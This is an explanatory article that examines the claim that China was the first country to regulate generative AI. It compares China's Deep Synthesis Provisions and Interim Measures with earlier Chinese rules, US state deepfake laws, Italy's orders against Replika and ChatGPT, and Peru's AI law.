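# The claim that China was the first country to regulate generative AI

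## The claim, who made it and the rules behind it

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, audio, video or similar content. In July 2023 China issued binding rules for companies that offer generative AI services to the public, and three weeks later a Chinese state newspaper described them as the first of their kind in the world. Foreign reporters, law firms and scholars made similar claims that summer and afterwards, sometimes in stronger words but more often in weaker ones. A single earlier rule anywhere would disprove the claim that China was "the first country to regulate generative AI", but not the claim that it was "one of the first". The European Union makes a partly competing claim to the first comprehensive AI law.

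### Two sets of rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, mainly controls online content and drafted two sets of rules that bear on the claim. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the CAC's usual process. The CAC raises its concerns with the top bodies of the Communist Party, writes a draft once they approve, and brings in other ministries as co-signatories at the end.

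The earlier set is the Deep Synthesis Provisions. "Deep synthesis" is a Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter content. According to Sheehan, the technology company Tencent popularised the term as a milder name for "deepfakes". The later set is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures). Both are departmental rules, which bind companies but rank below statutes and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet.

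| Step | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Draft for public comment | 28 January 2022 | 11 April 2023 |
| Signature | 25 November 2022 | 10 July 2023 |
| Publication | 11 December 2022 | 13 July 2023 |
| Entry into force | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

The CAC issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions jointly with the ministries of industry and public security, according to China Briefing's *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023*. It posted the text on its website 16 days later, according to the dates in Rahmat Lim's *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), a law firm's note. The official text of the Interim Measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), names seven agency heads as signatories, including the science minister, Wang Zhigang, whose ministry had not signed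 the earlier rules. It also records that a CAC meeting approved the measures on 23 May, seven weeks before they were signed, a step that most accounts leave out.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Deep Synthesis Provisions were signed, which Sheehan calls particularly poor timing. On paper the provisions already covered most generative AI, since they applied to synthetic text, images, voice and video. The CAC still judged them insufficient. The provisions were written with deepfakes in mind, and a label is less useful on a chatbot's output than on a fake video. They also applied only to services delivered over the internet. So the CAC wrote a second set of rules for almost exactly the same applications, this time out of concern about chatbots. The first set took ten months from draft to signature, and the second took three.

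Because of that overlap, anyone who calls the Interim Measures the first rules on generative AI has to explain why the Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January, do not count. If they do count, China's first rules came half a year earlier, and the list of foreign rules that might have come before them also changes.

### First in the world

The Chinese version of the claim appeared in Science and Technology Daily on 3 August 2023, twelve days before the Interim Measures took effect. In *First of Its Kind Regulation for Generative AI*, the reporter Li Linxu (2023) wrote that, "as the first of its kind in the world", the regulation had attracted attention across society and around the globe. The article makes the claim only there and in its headline. Li did not compare the rules with any other country's or quote anyone in support of the claim. The CAC official in the article talks about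 basic norms and healthy development, and a company founder talks about confidence in the industry. Li names two of the seven agencies behind the rules, the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

On 30 August the same newspaper printed a more modest claim. In *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, Gong (2023) cited the American broadcaster CNN for the view that China was becoming "one of the first countries in the world" to regulate generative AI. Gong also quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, who had written that China "moved faster than the U.S. government". Gong offered both as examples of global attention and praise. Neither supports the claim that China was first, because Scharre compared China only with the United States and CNN described it as one of the first countries.

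The strongest wording came from CMS, a European law firm. *China Promulgated Framework Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (18 August 2023) describes the Interim Measures as "the first regulation relating to AI generated content worldwide". This is wrong, as the article's own list of providers' duties shows. The list includes labelling images and videos under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, an earlier Chinese regulation relating to AI-generated content.

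The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had already made the claim on the day the rules were published. Che's story, *China sets out new rules for generative AI*, opened by calling them "the world's earliest and most detailed regulations" on generative AI models. Three days before, Sheehan's summary had referred to "some of the world's earliest and most detailed regulations" governing AI. Che probably took the phrase from Sheehan, though this is only a guess. If so, dropping "some of" turned a cautious statement about several Chinese rules into a claim that one of them was the earliest and most detailed in the world.

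### "First of its kind", place unstated

On 13 July, Arjun Kharpal of the American business channel CNBC described "first-of-its-kind rules governing generative artificial intelligence", but did not say whether they were the first in China or in the world. The news site OODA Loop reproduced the opening of his story. In April, a report at NBC DFW, a Texas television station, had described the draft rules as "the first of their kind in the country". At the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, the headline of *China's First-of-its-kind Rules Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests a world first, but the article begins with "China's first regulation governing generative AI services".

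*China is about to get tougher on deepfakes in an unprecedented way* (2022), a business news story of 22 December, had already used the phrase about the other set of rules, announcing a "first-of-its-kind regulation" on deepfakes. By Sheehan's account, the two sets of rules regulate nearly the same things, so it is hard to see how each could be the first of its kind.

### One of the first

Most careful writers hedged. CNN's Laura He, the source of Gong's quotation, wrote that China was "becoming one of the first countries in the world" to regulate the technology behind ChatGPT (He, in *China takes major step in regulating generative AI services like ChatGPT*). Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023), also from 13 July, describes the rules as "one of the world's first major moves to regulate the nascent technology". On 7 August, Liza Mark of the law firm Haynes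 Boone strengthened this to "one of the very first countries in the world" (Mark (2023), in *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*), in a sentence that otherwise matches CNN's almost word for word. Such repetition is a reason not to treat the number of articles making the claim as evidence for it, since a dozen may rest on one reporter's impression.

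*China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I* (Confino, 2023), an article in Fortune, makes a narrower claim than its headline suggests. It describes only one provision as among the first of its kind, the duty of AI companies to respect intellectual property, which it calls "some of the first explicit requirements in the world".

Other law firms limited the claim to a smaller area. DLA Piper's *China: New Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 20 July, calls the measures "the first of its kind in Asia". Clifford Chance's *China publishes Provisional Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), dated 1 August, describes them only as the first set of rules on generative AI in China. Firms like these advise companies on compliance, and their clients need to know what the Chinese rules require far more than which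 other countries have such rules.

The most carefully worded version of the claim is in Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a law paper from early 2024. Zhang writes that the draft of April 2023 made China "the first country to propose comprehensive rules" for generative AI. Because the wording is "propose", Zhang can date the claim from a non-binding draft, three months before the final text. "Comprehensive" excludes earlier rules that covered only one use of the technology, presumably including the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Zhang also writes that those provisions made China the first country to curb the growth of deepfakes.

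Zhang says China was first, but argues that the Interim Measures offer the Chinese public little protection. In Zhang's view, they serve mainly to signal to the industry that the government wants it to grow.

### What other Chinese outlets said

The regulator itself did not claim that China was first, and it would be a mistake to treat Li's half-sentence as the line of the Chinese state media. In the official question-and-answer text on the Interim Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, officials give three reasons for the rules: to carry out instructions from President Xi Jinping and the party leadership, to promote the healthy development of generative AI while addressing problems such as false information and discrimination, and to implement existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. They do not compare China with other countries, and they mention the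 outside world only to encourage international exchange and Chinese participation in making international rules.

Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the measures on 13 July. JW Insights' summary of that report, *Xinhua: China issues policy to manage generative AI services*, covers the issuing bodies, the dates and the aims, but does not mention a world first. Neither does *China issues new rules on generative AI* (Jin, 2023), a long report from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that a China Daily site carried on 24 July. It describes the rules, and the closest it comes to boasting is a remark from a researcher at a government-affiliated institute about how the measures would improve China's own system of AI governance.

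When the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect in January 2023, Global Times described them only as a first for China, although the newspaper tends to boast about the country. *China's first-ever deepfake rules go into effect* (2023) adds that even some European countries and the United States had few specific legal restrictions, which implies that some existed. It also quotes an analyst on the "forward-looking nature" of China's AI development. The larger claim, that these rules were the first in the world, came from outside, in the December news story and later in Zhang's paper.

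### Pride in Beijing, alarm in Washington

The claim suits both Chinese officials and American politicians who want a law passed, so neither group has much reason to question whether "first" is accurate. Sheehan writes that leaders in both countries like to point out that China produced some of the world's first binding AI regulations, the Chinese with pride and the Americans as a reason to act. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a geopolitical adversary write "the rules of the road". In June of that year another senator, Mark Warner, told a Politico conference that China was "very much ahead of the game", according to He.

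Sheehan thinks three larger goals drove China's rules: controlling information, addressing AI's social and economic effects on people in China, and leading in the technology itself. In his view, leadership in governance was a "nice-to-have", and China did not hurry in order to be first.

Sheehan's evidence comes partly from conversations with people involved in Chinese policy and partly from what China chose to regulate. China's first major binding regulation on algorithms, in 2021, dealt with recommendation systems, the software that decides what appears in a news or video feed. Hardly anyone in the international debate on AI governance was discussing those systems, and the regulation does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". Nobody outside China was talking about "deep synthesis" either. A government trying to impress a foreign audience would have picked a subject that audience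 cared about. Some of the Chinese policy people described going first as a nuisance. They had hoped to learn from the European Union's finished AI Act, but the Act was slow and they had to go ahead without an example to follow.

Others see more ambition in the rules. Tech Monitor's *China has just implemented one of the world's strictest laws on deepfakes* attributes the breadth of the Deep Synthesis Provisions partly to a wish to set the agenda for regulating new technologies. The law firm Slaughter and May, writing on the Interim Measures, suggests China may use its "first mover advantage" to frame the global discussion, and points to the clause on taking part in international rule-making.

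Sheehan's argument from obscure targets is hard to rebut for the 2021 and 2022 rules, but it is weaker for the Interim Measures. By the spring of 2023, chatbots were the most discussed subject in AI policy worldwide, so we can infer little about the motive from the choice to regulate them. Sheehan's study also came out on 10 July, three days before the final text, so Sheehan could assess only the draft. Still, the timing has a simple domestic explanation. ChatGPT had exposed a gap in rules that the CAC had only just finished, and Chinese companies were waiting to launch their own chatbots. China may later use the rules to its advantage, but that need not have been the reason for them.

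### The "world first" of November 2026

Chinese state media have since reported another first in the same field, which is easy to confuse with the one from 2023. On 24 November 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which is in charge of technical standards, told a press conference that China had led the development of 78 international standards on AI, 29 of them general and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. It also announced a guideline on the risks of generative AI, drafted with several other countries. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, this was the "world's first international standards proposal targeting generative AI governance".

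The word "proposal" is important, and it also appears in the headline of Xinhua's Chinese report, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026). The report gives the document's title, which translates roughly as "Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Guidance on responding to risks of generative AI systems". The risks it mentions are deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, which means corrupting a model through the data it learns from. Neither report names the partner countries or the body that will decide on the proposal.

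A day later, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online published *世界初の生成AIガバナンス推進の国際標準 中国が先頭に立ち提案* (2026). The headline begins with the "world's first" international standard for promoting generative AI governance and mentions only in its second half that the standard is a proposal. The article accurately reports that China is leading work on a draft, but someone who remembers only the first half of the headline may think the standard is finished.

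Even a finished international standard would not change who regulated first, because it is a technical document that companies follow by choice unless a law or contract obliges them to. The Interim Measures had been binding on companies in China for more than three years by the time of the press conference.

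## What the Chinese rules cover and how they bind

The Deep Synthesis Provisions count as China's first rules on generative AI if they cover the technology and bind the companies that offer it. Most of the answer is in the wording of the Provisions and the later Interim Measures on generative AI, which are both short, at 25 and 24 articles respectively.

### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

Article 23 defines deep synthesis technology as generative and synthetic algorithms that create text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other information. In the English version by Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, the list of examples starts with text generation and question-and-answer generation, which plainly covers chatbots. The list also includes music, face swapping, image restoration and 3D reconstruction.

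Deepfakes prompted the deep synthesis rules, but the rules also cover text tools. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, attributes this breadth to a May 2020 report in which Tencent's in-house think tank proposed the term "deep synthesis" and described uses in entertainment, education and health care. Officials, who until then had worried mostly about face swapping, adopted the term and its much wider meaning. Tencent may therefore have helped bring text tools under rules that would otherwise have missed them, though Sheehan allows that officials may have planned a broad regulation anyway. Sheehan treats deep synthesis as "what is today called generative AI".

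Providers must verify their users' real identities, for example by mobile or identity card number (Article 9), and review both what users enter and what the system produces (Article 10). Neither providers nor users may use the technology to make or spread fake news (Article 6). If a tool can edit faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to notify anyone whose face or voice they edit and to get that person's separate consent (Article 14). The article does not require the provider to check that users have done so.

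Under Article 16, providers must add a technical mark to everything their users generate or edit, in a way that does not interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a noticeable label on content that might confuse or mislead the public. The first service it lists is text generation that simulates a person, "such as intelligent dialogue and writing". Article 18 bans anyone from removing the mark or the label.

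Providers must also carry out a security assessment, or hire a professional institution to do so, for tools that generate faces or voices, or content that may touch on national security or the national image (Article 15). Broader duties apply to any service with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", which roughly means that it could influence what people think or help them organise. Its provider must assess new products before launch and file information in the algorithm registry, a government database created by China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. Companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service must also file.

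The provisions rely on penalties in existing laws (Article 22) and set none of their own. Article 21 lets the authorities order a provider to suspend user registration or other services if they find a serious security risk. The provisions therefore count as regulation, because they give companies duties that officials can enforce.

### The Interim Measures

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, according to Article 2 in the translation held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The same article exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) interprets this exemption as covering research and internal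 applications. A bank that runs a language model only for its own staff has no duties under the measures, so "China regulated generative AI" is too broad a description of them.

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars them from generating material that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false. Beyond censorship, it requires providers to take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms and choose training data, and to respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation.

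The rules on training data add the most to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which had only a general clause on data security and personal information. Under Article 7, providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information unless another legal ground applies. They must also take "effective measures" to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 covers manual data labelling, where people tag examples for a model to learn from. Providers must write clear tagging rules, train the labellers and spot-check their work.

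Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and an algorithm filing, as they did under earlier rules. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC notifies other authorities, who take "technical measures", which can include blocking access (Article 20). Penalties come from existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law (Article 21). Where those don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

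### A chatbot under both texts

Suppose a company in Shanghai opens a chatbot to the public, and the bot answers questions on any subject, including the news. These are the company's main duties under each set of rules:

| Matter | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Text and question-and-answer generation (Art. 23) | Text generated for the public (Art. 2) |
| Users | Verify real identities (Art. 9) | Sign service agreements with registered users (Art. 9) |
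| Illegal content | Review prompts and answers, act on violations and report them (Art. 10) | Stop and remove it, retrain the model, report it (Art. 14) |
| Training data | Keep it secure and protect personal information (Art. 14) | Use lawful sources, improve quality, control manual labelling (Arts. 7–8) |
| Labels | Technical mark, plus a visible label if the dialogue could mislead (Arts. 16–17) | Follow the Deep Synthesis Provisions (Art. 12) |
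| Assessment and filing | Required, because the bot could influence opinion (Arts. 19–20) | Required for the same reason (Art. 17) |
| Children | No specific duty | Prevent over-reliance and addiction (Art. 10) |

A company launching a generative AI service in China in February 2023 would already have had to check users' identities, review answers, label them and file its algorithm. The Interim Measures later added detailed duties on training data and a duty to protect children from addiction. They were China's first rules written specifically for generative AI, but earlier rules already applied to it.

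Article 12 of the Interim Measures supports this reading. It requires generative AI providers to label images and video "in accordance with" the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which implies that those provisions already apply to such content.

The CAC still uses the older rules against chatbots. It described one such case in a list of enforcement actions that Xinhua carried on 15 September 2026. A company in Sichuan offered AI text chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat. The company had not labelled the output or done the required security assessment, and the authorities ordered the mini-program offline. They cited the Deep Synthesis Provisions, newer labelling rules and a regulation on security assessments, but did not name the Interim Measures.

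### Law, regulation or rule

Under China's Legislation Law, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council issues administrative regulations. Departmental rules like these two must implement those laws and regulations and may not impose new duties without a basis in them. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey of Chinese AI regulation, describes the country's AI rules as departmental rules and normative documents (official documents that rank below departmental rules) under the basic laws on cybersecurity and data.

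Calling the Interim Measures the world's "first law" on generative AI therefore overstates their legal rank. "First administrative regulation" is also wrong, because Chinese law reserves that term for rules issued by the State Council. Article 20 lists the Measures separately from both categories when it refers to foreign services that break "laws, administrative regulations, or these Measures". "First binding rules" would describe the type of instrument correctly, whether or not they were first, because the Measures are binding even though they are called "interim".

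The Interim Measures' legal rank also explains why Article 1 names four statutes as their basis and Article 21 takes most of its penalties from statutes. The Deep Synthesis Provisions have the same rank and the same kind of basis, so their legal status is no reason to discount them and call the Interim Measures the first.

### What the CAC gave up after April

The April 2023 draft was considerably stricter. Its Article 2 covered the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products, according to the translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, 2023). The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as applying to those who develop or use such products to serve the public. If that was the intention, the research exemption in the final rules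 made an existing limit explicit, which still gave laboratories and companies a certainty they had lacked.

The draft also required generated content to be "true and accurate" and providers to be able to ensure the accuracy of their training data. No developer of a large language model could have guaranteed either. The final text calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. The CAC dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it had produced forbidden content, and a ban on profiling users from what they typed. It also limited security assessments, which the draft had required for every service offered to the public, to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people.

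Some of the deletions matter less than they seem. *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023), a note by the Law Library of Congress, lists the removal of a requirement that users register under their real names. This changed little for chatbots, because Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions still requires identity checks. The note also reports that the CAC removed providers' responsibility for the lawful origin of training data, which is misleading because Article 7 of the final text still requires lawful sources.

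The CAC also dropped the specific fine, which ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $13,920 at the time) and applied only to serious or uncorrected violations that no existing law or administrative regulation covered. Providers can still face fines under the Cybersecurity Law and the other statutes named in Article 21. The CAC kept the power to suspend a service, which most companies would fear more than the dropped fine.

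### Zhang's case that the rules protect little

Zhang argues that the measures offer weak protection, partly because of these changes. In Zhang's view, much of the text repeats existing law without defining anyone's rights. For example, providers must not infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but the measures do not explain what counts as infringement, which is still disputed in courts in many countries. Zhang also argues that the softer wording on accuracy lowered the standard of liability, from responsibility for the result to responsibility only for taking reasonable care.

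In Zhang's view, the industry badly needed the support that the measures signalled. The economy was weak, and investors were nervous after the government's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, which had cut the companies' market value by more than $1 trillion. Because several ministries had negotiated over the final text, investors could infer from its leniency that officials who favoured AI development had prevailed over those who wanted tighter control. Zhang adds that the signal is weaker because the rules are interim and the government can change course.

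Sheehan is more positive, writing that China's rules give citizens "meaningful protection from Chinese companies", though not the same protection from the party-state. But he was studying the 2021 and 2022 rules, which include concrete rights such as switching off a recommendation algorithm. His judgement is therefore compatible with Zhang's criticism of the later Interim Measures.

Zhang's own paper describes the security assessment as a licensing requirement that no other country had imposed on such services. The rules can be strict for companies and still protect users weakly if the assessment is mainly meant to control what models generate about politics.

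### From filing to licence

Article 17 formally requires an assessment and a filing, and a filing in China normally just creates an official record. According to Sheehan, this changed in 2023, when regulators began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe. At first they judged safety through informal exchanges with each company. In October 2023 a standards body proposed specific tests. Under the proposal, less than 4 percent of each training dataset had to be objectionable material, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. Sensitive subjects included ideology, politics, race and gender.

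By 31 October 2026, companies had completed the national filing for 1,245 generative AI services, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They had also registered 955 applications with local regulators, each using a model that someone else had already filed. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). National filings grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

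The 133 services added in September and October include three that run on the phone itself. These are similar to the offline uses that Sheehan found the Deep Synthesis Provisions did not cover. Every app already on the market must display the name of the model it uses and the model's filing or launch number.

These totals show that companies take the requirement seriously, but not how many models regulators rejected or whether filed models are any better for users.

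### Labels and enforcement since 2025

New labelling rules, in force since September 2025, turn the two levels of the Deep Synthesis Provisions into more specific duties. Providers must add an explicit label that people can see or hear, and an implicit one in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file. As the Sichuan case shows, the metadata must contain the nature of the content, the provider's name or code, and a content number. When users export content, the explicit label must go with it.

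Enforcement began well before these rules. Zhang notes that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and that Apple later removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. A report on the removals appeared on 1 August, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect.

The numbers were far larger in 2026. In April the CAC launched a national campaign against abuses of AI, and its first targets included unfiled models, weak content filters and missing labels. The CAC said on 6 July that the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and had removed nine open-source datasets. A second phase focused on what people publish with AI. Xinhua reported on 2 September that this phase had led to the removal of 5.61 million items and action against 49,000 accounts and more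 than 2,400 sites and apps.

The CAC does not break these figures down by rule, so it is unclear how many of the 14,000 products broke the Interim Measures. In the published examples, some accounts had passed off AI imitations of public figures as real, misled elderly people with digital salespeople, or made disturbing videos aimed at children. Others had only reworked classic novels such as *Journey to the West* in ways the regulator found vulgar. Acting against fraud and harm to children protects the public, which counts against Zhang's view, at least as a description of 2026, but policing the treatment of a classic novel has more to do with the state's control of culture.

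Penalties for companies can still be mild. The September 2026 list that includes the Sichuan mini-program also includes a Jiangsu company that ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models without a security assessment. Under the Interim Measures, the authorities ordered corrections and issued a warning. Eight of the ten cases on the list concern ordinary cybersecurity and personal data, and six of those ended in fines. Neither AI company was fined, although the one in Sichuan lost its service.

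## Whether anyone regulated generative AI earlier

Which country regulated first depends on whether one counts from the date a rule was proposed, adopted or brought into force. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nine months before the CAC published its draft on deep synthesis, but adopted the Act only in 2024. The date in force matters most for this claim, because a draft is not binding.

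Unlike "first country", "first in the world" also covers states and provinces. A regulator can apply an older law to generative AI, but counting every older law would make the question pointless, because laws on fraud, defamation and copyright applied to AI output as soon as anyone produced it. An official order against a particular AI service is a stronger candidate for earlier regulation, and Italy's privacy regulator issued two before the CAC published its draft of the Interim Measures.

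### American state laws on deepfakes

Virginia, Texas and California all passed laws against deepfakes in 2019, more than three years before the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect.

Virginia made it a crime in 2014 to spread or sell nude images of someone without permission in order to coerce, harass or intimidate, according to the history in the Code of Virginia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty*. The Virginia General Assembly's *HB2678* (2019) extended the crime to images that someone had made or altered to show a recognisable real person. The change took effect on 1 July 2019, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Virginia Takes First Step to Address "Deep Fake" Images and Video* (2019). The law covers images "created by any means whatsoever", so it applies whether a face was pasted in by hand or generated by AI. It does not hold internet providers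 responsible for what others post, and it places no duties on the makers of face-swapping tools.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) made it an offence, from 1 September 2019, to create a "deep fake video" and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. An earlier version, *An Act relating to the creation of a criminal offense*, defined such a video as one "created with artificial intelligence". Legislators dropped those words, perhaps in the House amendment that the Senate accepted on 25 May. The final definition covers any deceptive video that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened, so a campaign could break the law with a video of a lookalike actor, without using a computer to alter anything.

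California's governor approved two laws on 3 October 2019. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) bans people from maliciously distributing deceptive recordings or images of a candidate within 60 days of an election, unless they add a notice that the material has been manipulated. Candidates can sue for damages or ask a court to stop the distribution. The bill's text does not mention AI, although its sponsor predicted in the press release *New Election Integrity Measure* (2019) that it would "help deter nefarious deepfakes". Legislators set the law to expire on 1 January 2023 unless a later law extended it. *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019) lets people sue over sexually explicit digital depictions of themselves. California's restrictions began on 1 January 2020, according to the lawyers Mirell and Geller in *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes* (2019).

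These laws disprove the broadest version of the claim, that nobody anywhere had regulated AI-generated content before China. They are a second reason CMS was wrong to call the Interim Measures the first such regulation worldwide. They don't disprove the claim that China was the first country to regulate it, because a state legislature cannot make law for the whole United States.

The state laws are also much narrower than the Chinese rules. They let courts act against people who misuse a fake, but place no duties on the company whose software made it. The Chinese rules require companies to label output and check users even if no one has done harm. If "regulating generative AI" means regulating the companies that provide it, it is reasonable to set the state laws aside.

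### China's rules of 2019 and 2021

The earliest national rules that might count as regulating generative AI are Chinese. On 18 November 2019, the CAC, the culture and tourism ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audio and video services, which took effect on 1 January 2020, the same day as California's laws. *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (Mok, 2020) gives the same two dates as the official text, the CAC's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019).

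Most of the 19 articles concern ordinary video platforms, but four deal with content made using deep learning (the technique behind modern generative AI), virtual reality and similar technologies:

- Article 10 requires a security assessment when a provider launches an audio or video service based on these technologies that works like a news medium or could mobilise people.
- Article 11 requires providers and users to label "non-genuine" audio and video conspicuously. It also bans them from using the technologies to make or spread fake news.
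- Article 12 requires platforms to use detection tools. If they find unlabelled material, they must stop transmitting it until it has a label.
- Article 13 requires platforms to refute rumours that users spread with such material, and to report them to the authorities.

These clauses were a deliberate response to deepfakes. In a Q&A on the rules, a CAC official said "deepfakes" were making the risks of online video worse. Xinhua's *China issues regulation for online audio, video services* (2019) gave the same explanation in English.

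Under the 2019 rules, a Chinese company with a popular face-swapping video app had to label its output and check its users' identities from January 2020. Those rules would not have covered a chatbot that produced only text. The Deep Synthesis Provisions later imposed the same duties on a much wider range of services.

They probably have a lower legal rank too. The three agencies sent them to provincial offices as a notice, which suggests a normative document rather than a departmental rule. They still had force, because Article 18 lets officials punish violations under the Cybersecurity Law and other existing legislation.

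The strongest evidence that these rules count comes from the CAC itself. In an explanatory note to its January 2022 draft on deep synthesis, the CAC wrote that three earlier instruments already set requirements for algorithms that generate content and for audio and video made with deep learning: the 2019 rules, rules on the "ecosystem" of online content, and the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. It wanted the new provisions to be more systematic and specific. The note appears in Chinese below the translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). Han Kun listed the same three instruments in a June 2022 note on virtual humans and described their treatment of the subject as general. When the CAC published the final provisions that December, the news site Sixth Tone also reported that the provisions refined earlier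 laws, in *China Passes Landmark Regulation Targeting 'Deepfakes'*.

Han Kun explains that the recommendation rules define algorithmic recommendation to include generative technology. Regulators signed the rules on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 13, which the drafters added to the final text after the draft, bans using algorithms to generate fake news. Graham Webster notes in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* that it parallels Article 11 of the 2019 rules. Article 13 extended the ban from audio and video to written news.

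This evidence moves China's starting date earlier, but it doesn't make another country first. Zhang dates China's first curbs on deepfakes to early 2023, but China's national rules on deepfake video were three years old by then. The Interim Measures were at least the fourth set of Chinese rules to deal with generated content.

### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against the chatbot Replika in February 2023. Users can set up Replika as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, describes it as based on a generative AI system.

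According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Replika did not check users' ages and gave children unsuitable replies, even after they had said they were under age. Its privacy policy also did not explain how it used children's data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016, the Garante ordered the American developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately. Ignoring the order would have been a crime.

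On 30 March the Garante issued a similar order against OpenAI over ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). On 11 April, the day the CAC published its draft of the Interim Measures, the Garante set out its terms for lifting the order. Its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet seven conditions. For example, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training and let people object to this. It also had to correct false personal information in ChatGPT's answers or, if that was technically impossible, delete the person's data. It had to add an age check for users in Italy. OpenAI was given later deadlines to submit a plan for stronger age verification and to run a campaign in the Italian media about its use of personal data.

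Some of these conditions are more concrete than anything in the Interim Measures. But each order bound a single company and enforced duties that already applied to everyone who handles personal data in the EU. The orders show that a government had placed binding requirements on a generative AI service before July 2023, but they leave open whether China had the first rules written for such services. They also came after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect on 10 January, with the Replika order following 23 days later.

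The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The ruling was based almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026), so it has little bearing on whether privacy law covers chatbots and doesn't change the dates of the 2023 orders.

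### China's instruction to Tencent and Ant Group

China appears to have restricted ChatGPT before Italy did. Chinese authorities told Tencent and Ant Group to make sure that nobody could reach ChatGPT through their platforms, either directly or through other companies' apps. Zhang's source for this is a Nikkei Asia report of 22 February 2023, five weeks before the Italian order against OpenAI.

Italy acted against the developers, while China acted against companies that might have carried someone else's product. The Garante published its Replika order with the reasons and the legal basis, and gave Luka, as a foreign company, 60 days to challenge it in court. Zhang cites only the press report for the Chinese instruction and gives neither a legal basis nor an exact date.

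If an order to one company counts as regulation, it is unclear which country first acted against a generative chatbot. The Garante signed the Replika order on 2 February, and Chinese officials may have spoken to Tencent and Ant Group before or after that date. Neither action set new rules for the whole industry, so neither is a good basis for claiming to have regulated the technology first.

### Peru's AI law

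Peru published Law No. 31814 on 5 July 2023, five days before Chinese officials signed the Interim Measures. The law promotes the use of AI for economic and social development. It sets out general principles, leaves the details to later regulations, and does not single out generative AI.

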